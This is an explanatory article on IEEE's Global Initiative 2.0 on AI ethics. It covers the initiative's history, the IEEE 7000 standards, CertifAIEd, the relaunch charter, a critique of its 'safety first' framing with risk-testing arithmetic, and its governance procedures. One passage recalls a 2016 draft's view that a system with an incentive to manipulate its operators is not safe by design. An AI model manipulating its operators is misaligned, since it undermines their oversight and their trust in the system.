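# The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems

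## The 2016 initiative and its relaunch

The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems is a volunteer programme on the ethics and safety of AI. It belongs to the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of the engineers' organisation IEEE that develops technical standards. The programme began in April 2016 as a broad effort to bring ethics into the design of AI and robots, which IEEE calls autonomous and intelligent systems (AIS). Under the 2.0 name, it has turned towards generative AI and safety by design, in which developers treat safety as a requirement from the first design decision. IEEE has announced one report by title, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance".

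At the end of 2026 the initiative is formally active. IEEE SA renewed its charter in the spring, according to an IEEE list of approvals. In late November the initiative was still listed on IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS) Communities*, a web page of groups that welcome volunteers. The listing is weak evidence of how much work is going on, because nobody seems to be checking the page closely. Two other entries, including one for a group on agentic AI, have a description of research on automotive chips. The initiative's own entry could have been written in 2016, since it describes experts discussing the design of autonomous systems and does not mention generative AI.

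### IEEE SA and Industry Connections

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties write together under open rules and adopt by broad agreement. Nobody has to follow it unless a law, a contract or a customer's purchasing terms require it. IEEE SA, one of the large producers of such standards, had over 1,100 active standards and more than 500 in development when the initiative began, according to IEEE's launch announcement. In comments to the American aid agency USAID, IEEE-USA (2024) described the process as open to industry and other stakeholders and in line with the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards.

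The Global Initiative is an Industry Connections activity, a type of IEEE SA group in which people work out ideas before anyone drafts a standard. The possible outcomes of a sister activity, IEEE's *Responsible Innovation of AI and the Life Sciences*, include white papers, reports, proposals for standards, workshops, databases and computer code, but not finished standards. If an Industry Connections group wants a standard, it has to propose one, and a separate working group has to write it. A company can therefore claim to comply with IEEE 7001, a published standard on transparency, but not with the Global Initiative itself.

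### The launch

IEEE announced the programme in April 2016 as The Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. By December 2016 the name included "Artificial Intelligence", and by December 2017 it had become The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The current name adds "2.0" to that version.

In a background paper from the time of the second name change, IEEE said the initiative's purpose was to move beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology. The founders believed that attention to ethical values would both help innovation and calm public fear. They also wanted engineers to judge a system by its effect on human well-being as well as its technical performance.

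Anyone interested in the subject could join, as an individual or on behalf of an organisation, and IEEE sought participants from law, economics, philosophy, politics and health as well as engineering. The roboticist Raja Chatila chaired the initiative and John C. Havens was its executive director. An executive committee gave strategic direction. Under it, committees on particular topics were to propose standards projects and draft wording for codes of conduct, which open working groups would then discuss. Participants planned their first meeting in person for August 2016, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague.

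The initiative broadened its mission slightly in its first two years. In 2016 it aimed to ensure that "every technologist" had the education, training and power to put ethical considerations first. By late 2017 it had changed "technologist" to "stakeholder", and IEEE had added governments to its intended audience of universities and companies.

### Ethically Aligned Design

The initiative's main publication went through two public drafts before it reached a finished edition. The first draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), came out on 13 December 2016 with a request for comments by the following March. More than 100 people contributed. It had eight sections, each the work of one committee:

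- general principles
- embedding values into autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence
- personal data and individual control over it
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
- law

Each committee listed the problems it saw as "Issues" and responded with "Candidate Recommendations". The draft contained over eighty of these. Some were complaints about the profession, such as the absence of ethics from degree programmes. Others were technical gaps, such as the lack of any standard for verifying the design of autonomous weapons. The personal data committee asked whether a person might one day have an "algorithmic guardian", and a year later IEEE had a project on personal AI agents. The committee on general intelligence was already raising safety by design seven years before the relaunch, warning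 that developers might find it hard to retrofit safety into more capable systems.

IEEE received over two hundred pages of comments. It released the text under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence so that organisations could adopt any part of it without waiting for a final version.

Version 2 followed in December 2017. By then, the membership had grown from 100 experts to more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The draft contained over 120 issues and candidate recommendations. It added five sections to the existing eight, covering classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality and affective computing, the study of machines that detect or simulate emotion. Futurism's *The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Issues Guide on AI Ethics* reported thirteen committees, the same as the total number of sections.

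The second draft also opened with a short list of general principles: respecting human rights, prioritizing measures of well-being, keeping designers and operators accountable, making systems transparent and reducing the risk of misuse. Its language about very capable AI was more guarded than before. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 refers to "alleged" artificial general intelligence in a section heading, and it qualifies the warning that advanced systems could become dangerous and hard to correct with "according to some theories".

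Citing *Ethically Aligned Design* as IEEE's position on AI ethics overstates its status. IEEE stated in a disclaimer to version 2 that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent IEEE's views. For the final text, committees were to vote under IEEE SA's consensus rules on which "candidate recommendations" would become full recommendations, but the result would still not be an official IEEE position statement.

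That final text appeared in 2019, confusingly titled the "First Edition". *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), an article in IEEE's member publication, The Institute, reported that the work took three years and that thousands of experts gave feedback. That figure refers to people who commented, a much looser group than the contributors IEEE had counted for the drafts. An accompanying glossary gave up to six definitions of each term, because a word such as "autonomy" can mean different things to engineers, lawyers and philosophers. IEEE has continued to use the book, and in April 2024 IEEE-USA recommended it to USAID as a source of guidance for standards, certification and legislation.

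### The IEEE 7000 series

The other main output was proposals for standards. Members could recommend projects to IEEE based on their committee work, and the first approved was P7000, on handling ethical concerns during system design. (The "P" marks a project that IEEE has not yet published as a standard.) Two more were approved by December 2016, and a year later there were eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010. The table lists them with the status IEEE-USA reported in April 2024; some of the open projects may have been published since.

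| Project | Subject | Status in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Process for addressing ethical concerns during system design | Published |
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published, 2021 |
| P7002 | Data privacy process | Published, 2022 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | Still a project |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Still a project |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of employee data | Published, 2021 |
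| P7006 | Personal AI agent that manages an individual's data | Not on IEEE-USA's list |
| P7007 | Shared formal vocabulary for ethically driven robots | Published, 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging of users by robots and AI systems | Still a project |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | Still a project |
| P7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published, 2020, as a recommended practice |

So six of the eleven had been published after more than six years. The documents also differ in what they require of users. IEEE 7000 is a standard for how an organisation works. Its users identify the ethical values at stake while a system is still a concept, turn them into requirements, and keep records that let a reviewer trace each requirement back to a value. It does not certify that the finished product is ethical.

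IEEE 7001 is closer to an ordinary engineering standard. It defines levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test. A buyer or developer can write a System Transparency Specification before a system exists to set how transparent it must be, and an assessor can use a System Transparency Assessment to determine which level a system already in operation reaches.

The 2017 planners hoped that P7003, the bias project, would give developers benchmarking procedures, criteria for choosing validation data, and a way to state the limits within which an algorithm is fit for use. P7009, the fail-safe project, was to give developers a way to test and grade how safely a system fails, with advice on what to change if the grade was poor. For P7008, on nudging, the first task was to define a nudge, which the drafters took to be any open or hidden suggestion by a machine that aims to influence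 a user's behaviour or emotions.

IEEE described *Ethically Aligned Design* and the initiative's members as the inspiration behind the P7000 working groups. Those groups, which anyone could join, wrote the standards, so the initiative deserves credit for the origin of the projects but not for the text of the standards. The series has kept growing, and by April 2024 it included projects on the trustworthiness of news sources, machine-readable privacy terms and AI that imitates empathy. A document numbered in the 7000s therefore did not necessarily begin with the 2016 initiative.

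### CertifAIEd and the other offshoots

IEEE SA also developed a certification scheme from its work on AI ethics, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS). It started in 2018 as an Industry Connections activity with its own charter. In November of that year, the safety engineer Ali Hessami, who chaired the IEEE 7000 working group until the standard was published in 2021, became the programme's vice-chair and process architect. According to *Ali Hessami*, a biography on the website of the data protection conference CPDP, the programme developed six suites of ethics criteria and a system for assessing products against them, under the brand name CertifAIEd.

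In June 2022 the programme moved from Industry Connections to the IEEE Conformity Assessment Program (ICAP), which runs IEEE's certification schemes. IEEE (2022) listed the activity as terminated, with the note "Graduated to ICAP". IEEE still offers CertifAIEd to both professionals and organisations, according to a page it last updated in September 2026. The framework covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A company that wants an outside assessment of its AI system would go to CertifAIEd rather than the Global Initiative.

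The approvals of June 2022 show how far IEEE SA's work on AI ethics had spread. That day, a separate initiative on AI and well-being had its charter renewed, and an activity began on a best practice guide for ethically aligned standards. A playbook on trusted data and AI for finance had "graduated", while an initiative on AI risk and impact frameworks ended. Each activity had its own number, but such work often resembles the Global Initiative's in subject and vocabulary, so it is easy to credit to the wrong group.

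### The relaunch

Generative AI prompted IEEE SA to return to the original programme. On 9 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, IEEE SA issued a communique on generative AI applications. According to IEEE-USA's summary, the communique noted that large language models had started a worldwide discussion of the benefits and possible harms of AI, and of the standards and other measures needed for scientific integrity and public safety. Both concerns also appear in the opening paragraph of IEEE's current introduction to the Global Initiative 2.0.

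The initiative's executive committee deliberated during 2023 and agreed on what IEEE calls a "renewed iteration". Such a plan needs a charter to take effect. This charter, the Industry Connections Activity Initiation Document (ICAID), sets out an activity's purpose, deliverables and term. The sequence after the committee's agreement is unclear because the new name does not match the approvals. IEEE SA approved a renewal numbered IC16-002-05 on 8 April 2024, but IEEE (2024) still listed it under the old title. The name "2.0" appears with the next renewal, IC16-002-06, in a list that IEEE posted in March 2026 and again in April.

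The charter describes the initiative as having run for "over eight years", which, counted from April 2016, would date the text to 2024 or later. Someone writing in March 2026 would more naturally have said "nearly ten". The new programme therefore probably dates from around the 2024 renewal, and the approvals list probably kept the old title. This is an inference, because IEEE has given no approval date for a first charter under the new name. The start date affects how one judges its pace, since by December 2026 the initiative had worked under its new aims for either more than two and a half years or less than one.

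It is also unclear who led the relaunch. IEEE names no chair on the initiative's page or in the introduction on the group's own site, and that site's history page has only the old mission statement. Chatila and Havens may no longer hold their earlier posts. IEEE's *PLant Positive Community Biographies 03 2024* (2024) lists Havens as Global Director of IEEE Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability programme, but he may also have kept a role in the Global Initiative.

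## What the relaunched initiative sets out to do

The charter of the Global Initiative 2.0 sets out four focus areas: standards, toolkits, a community of "AI Safety Champions" and a campaign to promote the IEEE 7000 series. It also calls for AI governance to do more than mitigate risks, and the initiative plans to make that argument in the report "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". In its public summary of the charter, IEEE says the focus areas may change as the work goes on, and it sets no deadlines or measures of success for them.

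### The four focus areas

The most ambitious item is a possible new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. IEEE promises only "an exploration", led by a dedicated subgroup. The subgroup would have to identify gaps in existing standards and turn them into proposals that a working group could take up.

Finding a gap may be difficult, because other IEEE committees are already working on the same technology. The IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) has dozens of open projects. IEEE's list of them in October 2026 included P3419 on evaluating large language models, P3403 on processing their training data, P3394 on how AI agents communicate and P3511 on managing the risks of generative AI. IEEE (2026) reports that between June and September it also approved a standard on running language models efficiently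 and opened a project on the quality of training data for generative AI.

One plausible gap is the ethics of general-purpose models. IEEE 7000 requires an early search for values, which is easier for a hiring tool than for a language model whose developer does not know most of the ways customers will use it.

The toolkits are meant to give practical guidance to particular industries and parts of government, in line with IEEE SA's certification and impact assessment work. To be useful, a toolkit would have to turn general principles into things a hospital or ministry can use, such as questions for suppliers, model contract terms and a list of records to keep. IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), a certification programme that belongs to CertifAIEd rather than the Global Initiative, gives an idea of the level of detail. It draws on IEEE 7000 and on IEEE 2089, a standard for age-appropriate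 design, to turn children's rights and needs into design decisions, and it has a structured scheme for assessing the product.

The "AI Safety Champions" would share best practices and offer expertise inside and outside IEEE, building on the network of people from the 2016 initiative. IEEE's summary includes no criteria for becoming a champion and no list of duties. A company might reasonably take the title as a sign of competence and ask a champion to review a design, which would be a mistake if anyone could get the title by asking. At a minimum, the initiative would have to publish each champion's name and areas of expertise.

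The fourth area is a campaign to "revitalise" the IEEE 7000 series and demonstrate its "cross-uses", which presumably means using several of the standards together. This is the most achievable of the four areas because it needs no new standards. The most helpful product would be a complete published case showing how much of the paperwork overlaps and where the requirements conflict. For example, the developer of a customer service chatbot could use IEEE 7000 to identify the values at stake, IEEE 7002 to handle personal data and IEEE 7001 to set how transparent the system must be.

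IEEE uses its most urgent language about disinformation and misinformation. It says that generative AI's role in spreading them, and the effect on politics and public trust, demand "immediate and thoughtful attention". But none of the four focus areas mentions the subject. The initiative could address it through, for example, standards for labelling AI-generated content or a toolkit for election officials. The subject also fits poorly with safety by design, because a model that writes persuasive text for a campaign is working as its developer intended, and whether it does harm depends largely on who uses it and how the text spreads.

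### The argument against risk framing

IEEE describes the planned report as the start of a "new paradigm" for AI governance. Governance would move from "merely mitigating risks" to building a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design" into the design of AI, assessments over its lifecycle and the development of generative models from the outset. The public summary and the text on the group's own site both break off mid-sentence at "This paradigm shift challenges the risk-centric". IEEE therefore gives its conclusion without defining the Safety First Principle or explaining what is wrong with a focus on risk.

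IEEE also says on the group's site that safety is a well-established concept in reliability engineering, but that people often misuse and misunderstand it when they apply it to sociotechnical systems, whose behaviour depends on people and institutions as well as machinery. This is a fair point. An engineer can define failure for a valve and measure how often it happens, but it is much harder to say when a chatbot that offers companionship to a lonely user has failed.

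Other researchers also criticize current risk management for AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems and were designed for narrower ones. Newer safety practices at the frontier often fit badly with established risk frameworks, or may even undermine them. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank CFG, reports that government agencies in other safety-critical industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers have to show that their products are safe enough, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Both findings support the complaint that AI risk management is in poor shape, but they are also reasons to improve it, so they give only limited support to a report that argues for moving beyond it.

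### Why safety needs a threshold

The main problem with replacing risk with safety is that engineers commonly define safety in terms of risk. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish Guide 51 for people who write safety requirements into standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, gives almost the same definition of safety for energy storage systems and adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

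ISO and IEC also warn against using the word "safe" loosely. They note that the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, when every product carries some risk. They advise writers of standards to state the actual objective wherever possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By that advice, "Safety First Principle" is a poor name for a requirement, because a developer cannot tell from it what to achieve.

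Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives 10 million medical answers a month and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 dangerous answers a month. A developer who puts safety first still has to decide whether 100 is too many. The decision depends on how serious the harm would be, how many users check with a doctor and what users would have done without the chatbot. If the only acceptable number is zero, the developer can never release the product.

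Showing that the chatbot meets a threshold also takes many tests. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* tests. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 tests without a dangerous answer. If one turns up, the total rises to about 474,000.

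A doctor who spent one minute judging each of 300,000 answers would need 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The test questions would have to resemble real users' questions, and a major update to the model could mean starting again. Even then, a perfect result would only show that the chatbot probably gives fewer than 100 dangerous answers a month.

### What early design can do

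The cost of testing is also the best argument for safety by design, because early design choices can remove hazards that later testing can only measure. In Guide 51, ISO and IEC rank inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. They reason that protective features built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

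In the chatbot example, a notice that AI can make mistakes is information for users, and a filter that blocks suspicious drug doses is a guard. An inherently safer design would prevent the model from composing doses and let it display only those from an approved drug reference. The developer would then not need hundreds of thousands of tests to measure how often the model invents a dose. The chatbot might still bring up the wrong entry, but that fault is narrower and easier to test for.

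The 2016 initiative had already made this argument in the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, using an example from programming. The developers of the C language chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text. This left programs open to buffer overflow attacks, which were still among the most common and damaging security problems decades later. The developers might have avoided the problem if they had thought about security at the time.

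The draft also set a stricter test for "safe by design" than anything in the public summary of the new charter. A system would pass only if it didn't need monitors, tripwires or limits on its actions when everything went to plan. A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators would fail, even if restrictions prevented it from doing so. Under the draft, developers would still use these restrictions, but as a backup.

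Developers probably cannot build a large language model to that standard. They train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they often cannot find or remove the source of a dangerous answer. The 2016 committee expected a similar problem. It thought that realistic AI systems would combine human design with trial-and-error search, and that the more a system relied on brute search, the harder it might be to align with its operators' interests. Another committee warned in the same draft that, for the foreseeable future, developers would probably be unable to guarantee that a system behaves as intended in every circumstance.

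A design choice can also create a new danger. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses will never give a wrong dose, but a parent with a feverish child at night may then guess. ISO and IEC tell writers of standards to make sure that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable risk, and checking for that is a form of risk assessment.

The initiative is right that developers should consider safety early, because those who wait until after training a model have already lost some of the best options. Its case for treating safety by design as an alternative to risk management is weaker, because design reduces the number of hazards but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable. To be useful in practice, the report would have to specify which design measures developers should take, who sets the tolerable level of risk, and what evidence is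 enough.

IEEE has a narrower project that avoids much of this difficulty. P3462, which IEEE approved in March 2024, applies safety by design to the development, deployment and maintenance of generative models to protect children from sexual abuse. It deals with a single hazard that almost everyone wants to eliminate, so there is less disagreement about what society should tolerate. The project is sponsored by C/AISC rather than the Global Initiative.

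### The risk-based approach of P3396

P3396, another C/AISC project, is a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. IEEE approved the project in September 2023, and the working group was still drafting the text in October 2026. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025) explains the thinking behind P3396, but carries a disclaimer that it is not an IEEE standard and represents only its authors' views.

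Tong and colleagues separate process risks from outcome risks. Process risks come from how people build or operate a system, and include biased training data, poor testing and weak oversight. Outcome risks are the harms that a system's outputs cause. Tong and colleagues give priority to outcomes because they think a flaw in development matters mainly for what it might lead to. They argue that a perfectly transparent model can still produce harmful content, while a system from an imperfect process may do little harm.

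They then sort AI outputs into four types, each with its own dangers:

- **Perception-level information**, such as a realistic fake video, can deceive people about what happened.
- **Knowledge-level information**, such as an answer to a factual question, can be false.
- **Decisions and action plans**, such as medical advice or a loan decision, can lead to unsafe or unfair results.
- **Control tokens**, such as passwords and computer commands, can open the way to security breaches.

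The sorting affects what assessors check and who is responsible. If the chatbot explains what a drug does, assessors should mainly check accuracy. If it tells a user to take the drug, they should check whether acting on the advice is safe, and more people become responsible. The developer should build in limits on dangerous recommendations. The deployer, such as a hospital, should test the system in its own setting and provide human oversight, and users should check important advice with an expert. The authors also want regulators to set rules for sensitive uses.

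This approach is also more specific about disinformation than the Global Initiative's charter. For fake images and video, Tong and colleagues recommend watermarks and rules against deceptive use. For false statements of fact, they recommend better training, fact-checking and links to sources.

Their case for putting outcomes first is strong when harms are frequent enough to count, but weaker when harms are rare and severe. Before release there may be no outcomes to examine, and ruling out even a moderately rare failure takes many tests, as the chatbot example shows. Evidence about the process may then be the best available. The four types may also suit AI agents less well, since an agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look harmless. The authors plan to examine whether autonomous agents need new categories.

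The two approaches are more compatible than the title "Beyond Risk Framing" suggests. A developer could use P3396's categories to identify the likely harms and then design the system to prevent as many as possible. But Tong and colleagues propose what to measure without setting limits, so their framework also doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable.

### What continued and what changed

The initiative addressed safety and ethics at the design stage from the beginning. In 2016 its members already wanted a certification scheme, an independent body to check products against ethical criteria, and review boards to follow projects on very capable AI from the start. At the launch, the IEEE Standards Association (2016) also planned to build consensus for "standards, certifications and codes of conduct".

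Safety, the subject of one committee in 2016, is now the initiative's guiding principle. Human well-being, which IEEE put at the centre of the initiative's goal in 2017, does not appear in the public summary of the new charter, and neither do codes of conduct. The relaunched initiative also has existing standards to promote, which the original did not have when it began.

| | 2016 initiative | Global Initiative 2.0 |
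|---|---|---|
| Technology in view | Autonomous and intelligent systems in general, including robots, weapons and possible future general AI | The same broad field, with more attention to generative AI and large language models |
| Guiding idea | Ethical values and human well-being as priorities in design | A "Safety First Principle" and safety by design |
| Planned outputs | *Ethically Aligned Design*, and proposals for standards, certifications and codes of conduct | The "Beyond Risk Framing" report, toolkits, a community of AI Safety Champions, and a campaign for the IEEE 7000 series |
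| Relation to existing standards | Proposed new projects, which became the IEEE 7000 series | Promotes the IEEE 7000 series and explores an additional family for generative AI |

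## How to take part and how a proposal becomes a standard

People who work on AI or its effects can apply to join the Global Initiative through an online form. Members can help write reports and propose standards, but only IEEE SA's Standards Board can approve a standard. The process usually takes years. Two other bodies decide whether the initiative keeps its charter.

### How an activity starts, continues and ends

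A group that wants to start an Industry Connections activity writes a charter, called an ICAID, and sends it to the administrator of the Industry Connections Committee (ICCom). IEEE SA (2023) sets out the procedure in the committee's operations manual, which it last revised in April 2025. The administrator numbers each charter. The Global Initiative's number, IC16-002, means it was the second submitted in 2016. Two further digits appear to show the version, so IC16-002-06 would be the sixth.

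ICCom has 30 days to schedule a review, and it invites the proposers to present their plan. It then makes a recommendation to the IEEE SA Entity Collaborative Activities Governance Board (CAG), which decides. ICCom has at least five members, and the CAG's chair appoints them for a year at a time, according to IEEE SA's *About the Industry Connections Committee (ICCom)*. The CAG's members represent organisations that belong to IEEE SA, such as companies, universities and government agencies, so representatives of organisations decide whether an ethics programme continues, even though individuals may do much of the work.

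ICCom approves most proposals unanimously but defers some. IEEE SA's minutes show that in June 2025 ICCom deferred a plan for principles on AI used in evaluating family violence. It recommended a refined version in September. ICCom also deferred a proposal on a "6G democratic architecture" in June, and in September it asked the proposers to work further on the deliverables, motivation and goals.

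ICCom reviews each approved activity at least once a calendar year, using a report from the activity's chair. The manual sets no standard length for a charter, but two years seems to be normal. For example, the CAG approved new activities on green hydrogen and marine carbon dioxide removal in April 2024 and renewed both in spring 2026.

ICCom can also recommend a shorter term. In June 2025 it gave two activities from 2017 a single year "with the intent to find a pathway to graduation". An activity graduates when its work moves to something more permanent, such as a standards project. A year later, according to IEEE, the CAG renewed the activity on digital identity and closed the one on brain-machine interfaces.

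An activity can close because it has finished its deliverables, because its term has expired or because its chair asks. IEEE can list an activity as "Terminated" even if it succeeded. For example, a sister programme on the ethics of extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) graduated to a standards project, P7030, in December 2024, according to IEEE SA's minutes from that month. IEEE put the programme under "Terminated" in its list of CAG decisions for the same day.

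### The 2026 renewal

The best record of ICCom's view of the Global Initiative is from the previous renewal. The committee unanimously recommended version 05 of the charter on 26 March 2024, and the CAG approved it 13 days later. Members also discussed making deliverables "more specific and measurable", according to IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2024). The same criticism would apply to the four focus areas in the current public summary.

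The CAG probably approved version 06 in the last two weeks of March 2026. IEEE SA's *ICCom Meeting Information* lists a meeting for 19 March, and IEEE posted the renewal before the end of the month. The CAG's next in-person meeting was not until 15 April, but the group can approve charters electronically. In 2025 it took nine days to act on ICCom's recommendations from June and twelve days to act on those from September. IEEE's April list differs from the March one only in the number of an unrelated activity, so it is probably a correction, not a second approval.

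IEEE has not published the length of the new term or any conditions attached to it. The CAG probably granted the usual two years, which would keep the charter running until spring 2028. The last renewal lasted that long, and ICCom's 2024 minutes label one-year extensions as such. A one-year term would end in spring 2027, only a few months from now, so anyone thinking of joining may want to ask about the length first.

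The minutes contain little about progress since 2024. ICCom's agendas for June and September 2025 included reviews of 25 other activities but not the Global Initiative, whose annual review may have fallen in March or November. The committee is also becoming more demanding. According to IEEE SA's minutes of September 2025, it discussed "stricter deliverables that lead to standards activities". If ICCom acts on that, the initiative's next renewal may be harder unless it can show a finished report or a standards proposal.

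### Who runs the initiative and who can join

The initiative had an executive committee in 2023, when it agreed to the relaunch, but IEEE does not publish the names of its current members or officers. Raja Chatila, who chaired the 2016 initiative, was a guest at the ICCom meeting that reviewed the 2024 renewal. John C. Havens, its former executive director, attended two ICCom meetings in 2025 as IEEE SA staff. Their attendance does not show that either man still has a role in the initiative.

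IEEE mentions only one subgroup, which is to explore standards for generative AI. There may be others, but IEEE has not announced any on safety, trust or AI agents. It has separate activities on trust technology and on evaluating multi-agent systems, each with its own charter.

Groups use the ICAID form to describe how they manage themselves and which rules they follow, so a prospective member should ask for the current ICAID and the latest status report before committing much time. The 2026 roster lists Jessica O'Hanlon as ICCom's administrator, and her office would be a sensible place to ask first.

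IEEE invites participation from anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or regulation of these systems, or in "messaging around" them. Every activity's charter specifies whether membership is individual-based or entity-based. Any person can join an individual-based activity. Only organisations can be members of an entity-based one, though the chair may admit individual experts as non-voting advisers. The wording of the invitation suggests that the Global Initiative is individual-based, but a freelance researcher may want to check.

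Participants do not have to belong to IEEE, though ICCom discussed in December 2024 whether officers should. Participants must follow IEEE's code of ethics and disclose their employer and other affiliations. They may not discuss the terms of patent licences or ongoing lawsuits at meetings. IEEE owns the copyright in whatever the group produces. The group can restrict its working documents to members, IEEE staff and ICCom, which may be one reason the public record is so thin.

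A member who is unhappy with how the group is run can complain to ICCom, which appoints three of its own members to hear both sides. Members may not make "issues of disagreement" public without ICCom's consent, which may put some people off. This restriction appears in a passage about procedural disputes, so it probably does not stop members from criticising AI companies or policies. Academics and campaigners who expect to speak freely about the initiative's own work should still find out before they join whether it would restrict them.

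### Choosing between a report, a standard and certification

Suppose a member thinks companies should warn users when an update changes how a chatbot handles medical questions. The member could try to get this into a report, a standard or a certification scheme.

A report or toolkit is the quickest option. The group could explain why silent updates are dangerous and include a model notice for companies to copy. IEEE SA gives every activity a free shared workspace, public website and publishing advice, but charges for technical writing. The first draft of the initiative's own report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out eight months after the 2016 launch, and IEEE-USA was still recommending the book in 2024.

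However, no company has to follow a report, and drafts must carry a statement that nobody should use them to show compliance. Reports also depend on volunteers, who can lose interest or keep widening the scope. Finished papers may be hard to find, as ICCom was still discussing a better system for storing white papers in December 2024.

A standard has more force, because a hospital could require compliance with it in a contract with a chatbot supplier. The standard could specify which changes require a notice, what the notice must include and how soon users must receive it. Under the manual, Industry Connections groups are not to develop such material themselves if it belongs in a standards project. The member would need a Project Authorization Request (PAR), which defines the scope of the proposed standard, and normally a standards committee willing to oversee the work.

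If the Standards Board approves the PAR, a working group writes the draft. A wider group then votes on the draft and sends comments, which the working group must address. Finally, the board checks that the process was open and balanced and reached consensus, then decides whether to approve the standard, as the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* explains.

The board considered proposals four times in 2026, with deadlines five to seven weeks before each set of meetings. The last deadline that year was 19 October, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Governance Meetings Schedule*, so a new proposal will have to wait until 2027. That delay is short compared with the time it takes to write a standard. A project can lack a committee to oversee it, overlap with an existing project, or stall because the working group cannot agree. The person who had the idea also gives up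 control of it, since the working group may change the text completely.

Joining an existing project may be easier. The P7000 working groups were free and open to anyone, and a member with a narrow idea might get a clause added to one of IEEE's many AI projects without going through the Global Initiative.

Certification suits requirements that an outsider can check. An assessor could easily confirm that a company sent a notice within seven days of an update, but would struggle to decide whether the company "puts safety first". A certificate is also simpler for customers to use than a long standard. But a scheme needs trained assessors and companies willing to pay for them.

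IEEE has not published a way for outsiders to add to the CertifAIEd criteria, so it is also unclear how an idea from the Global Initiative would get into them. A member would probably have to approach the certification staff directly.

### The path of IEEE 7000

The formal route can take about five years, as it did for IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical concerns in system design. By December 2016 IEEE had approved P7000 as the initiative's first standards project. An open working group then wrote the text, separately from the committees that were writing *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE published the standard in 2021, two years after the finished edition of the book.

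This was one of the faster projects. The standard on algorithmic bias was still unfinished in April 2024 and came out in January 2025, after what Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* describes as a "7-year journey". The table compares these projects with the book and the certification scheme.

| Route | Example | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | *Ethically Aligned Design* | April 2016 | First draft in December 2016, finished edition in 2019 | Eight months to a draft, three years in all |
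| Standard | IEEE 7000, ethical concerns in design | 2016 | Published in 2021 | About five years |
| Standard | IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | 2017 | Published in January 2025 | About seven years |
| Certification | CertifAIEd | 2018 | Moved to IEEE's certification programme in June 2022 | About four years |

If the board approved a generative AI standard as a project in early 2027, the standard would appear around 2032 at the pace of IEEE 7000, or 2034 at the pace of the bias standard. Developers will have replaced today's models many times by then, so detailed rules about how current chatbots work would probably be out of date when published. The subgroup on generative AI would do better to propose standards on matters that change slowly, such as what records a developer keeps, who is responsible for a failure and when users must be told about a change. It could put advice on particular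 kinds of models into reports, which are easier to update.

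## How to tell what the initiative has produced

The relaunched initiative has no published output that an outsider can find. In late October 2026, IEEE still wrote on the initiative's page that it "will work on" the "Beyond Risk Framing" report, and listed no finished toolkits or standards proposals. Other groups inside and outside IEEE have worked on similar subjects, often with some of the same people, so readers can easily credit the initiative with those groups' work.

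### A test for authorship

A document counts as the initiative's work if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its authors state that they wrote it for the Global Initiative 2.0, or under the activity number IC16-002.
- IEEE SA publishes it as the initiative's work.
- The initiative lists it as a deliverable in a status report to ICCom, the IEEE SA committee that oversees such activities.

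A status report is good evidence because ICCom uses it to review the activity, which gives the group a strong reason to list what it has finished. It is also the hardest evidence to get. In the March 2024 minutes, IEEE SA linked to the initiative's status report and a marked-up copy of its charter, but outsiders cannot read the status report. A prospective member who asks for the latest report could also ask for the marked-up charter, which would show what the renewal changed.

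Other signs, such as a number in the 7000s, are much weaker. IEEE approved P7018, a project on security and privacy in generative pretrained models, in June 2023, while the initiative was still deliberating about its relaunch. The project's sponsor is C/AISC, the Computer Society's AI committee, even though its subject sounds like the new family of standards that the initiative promised to explore.

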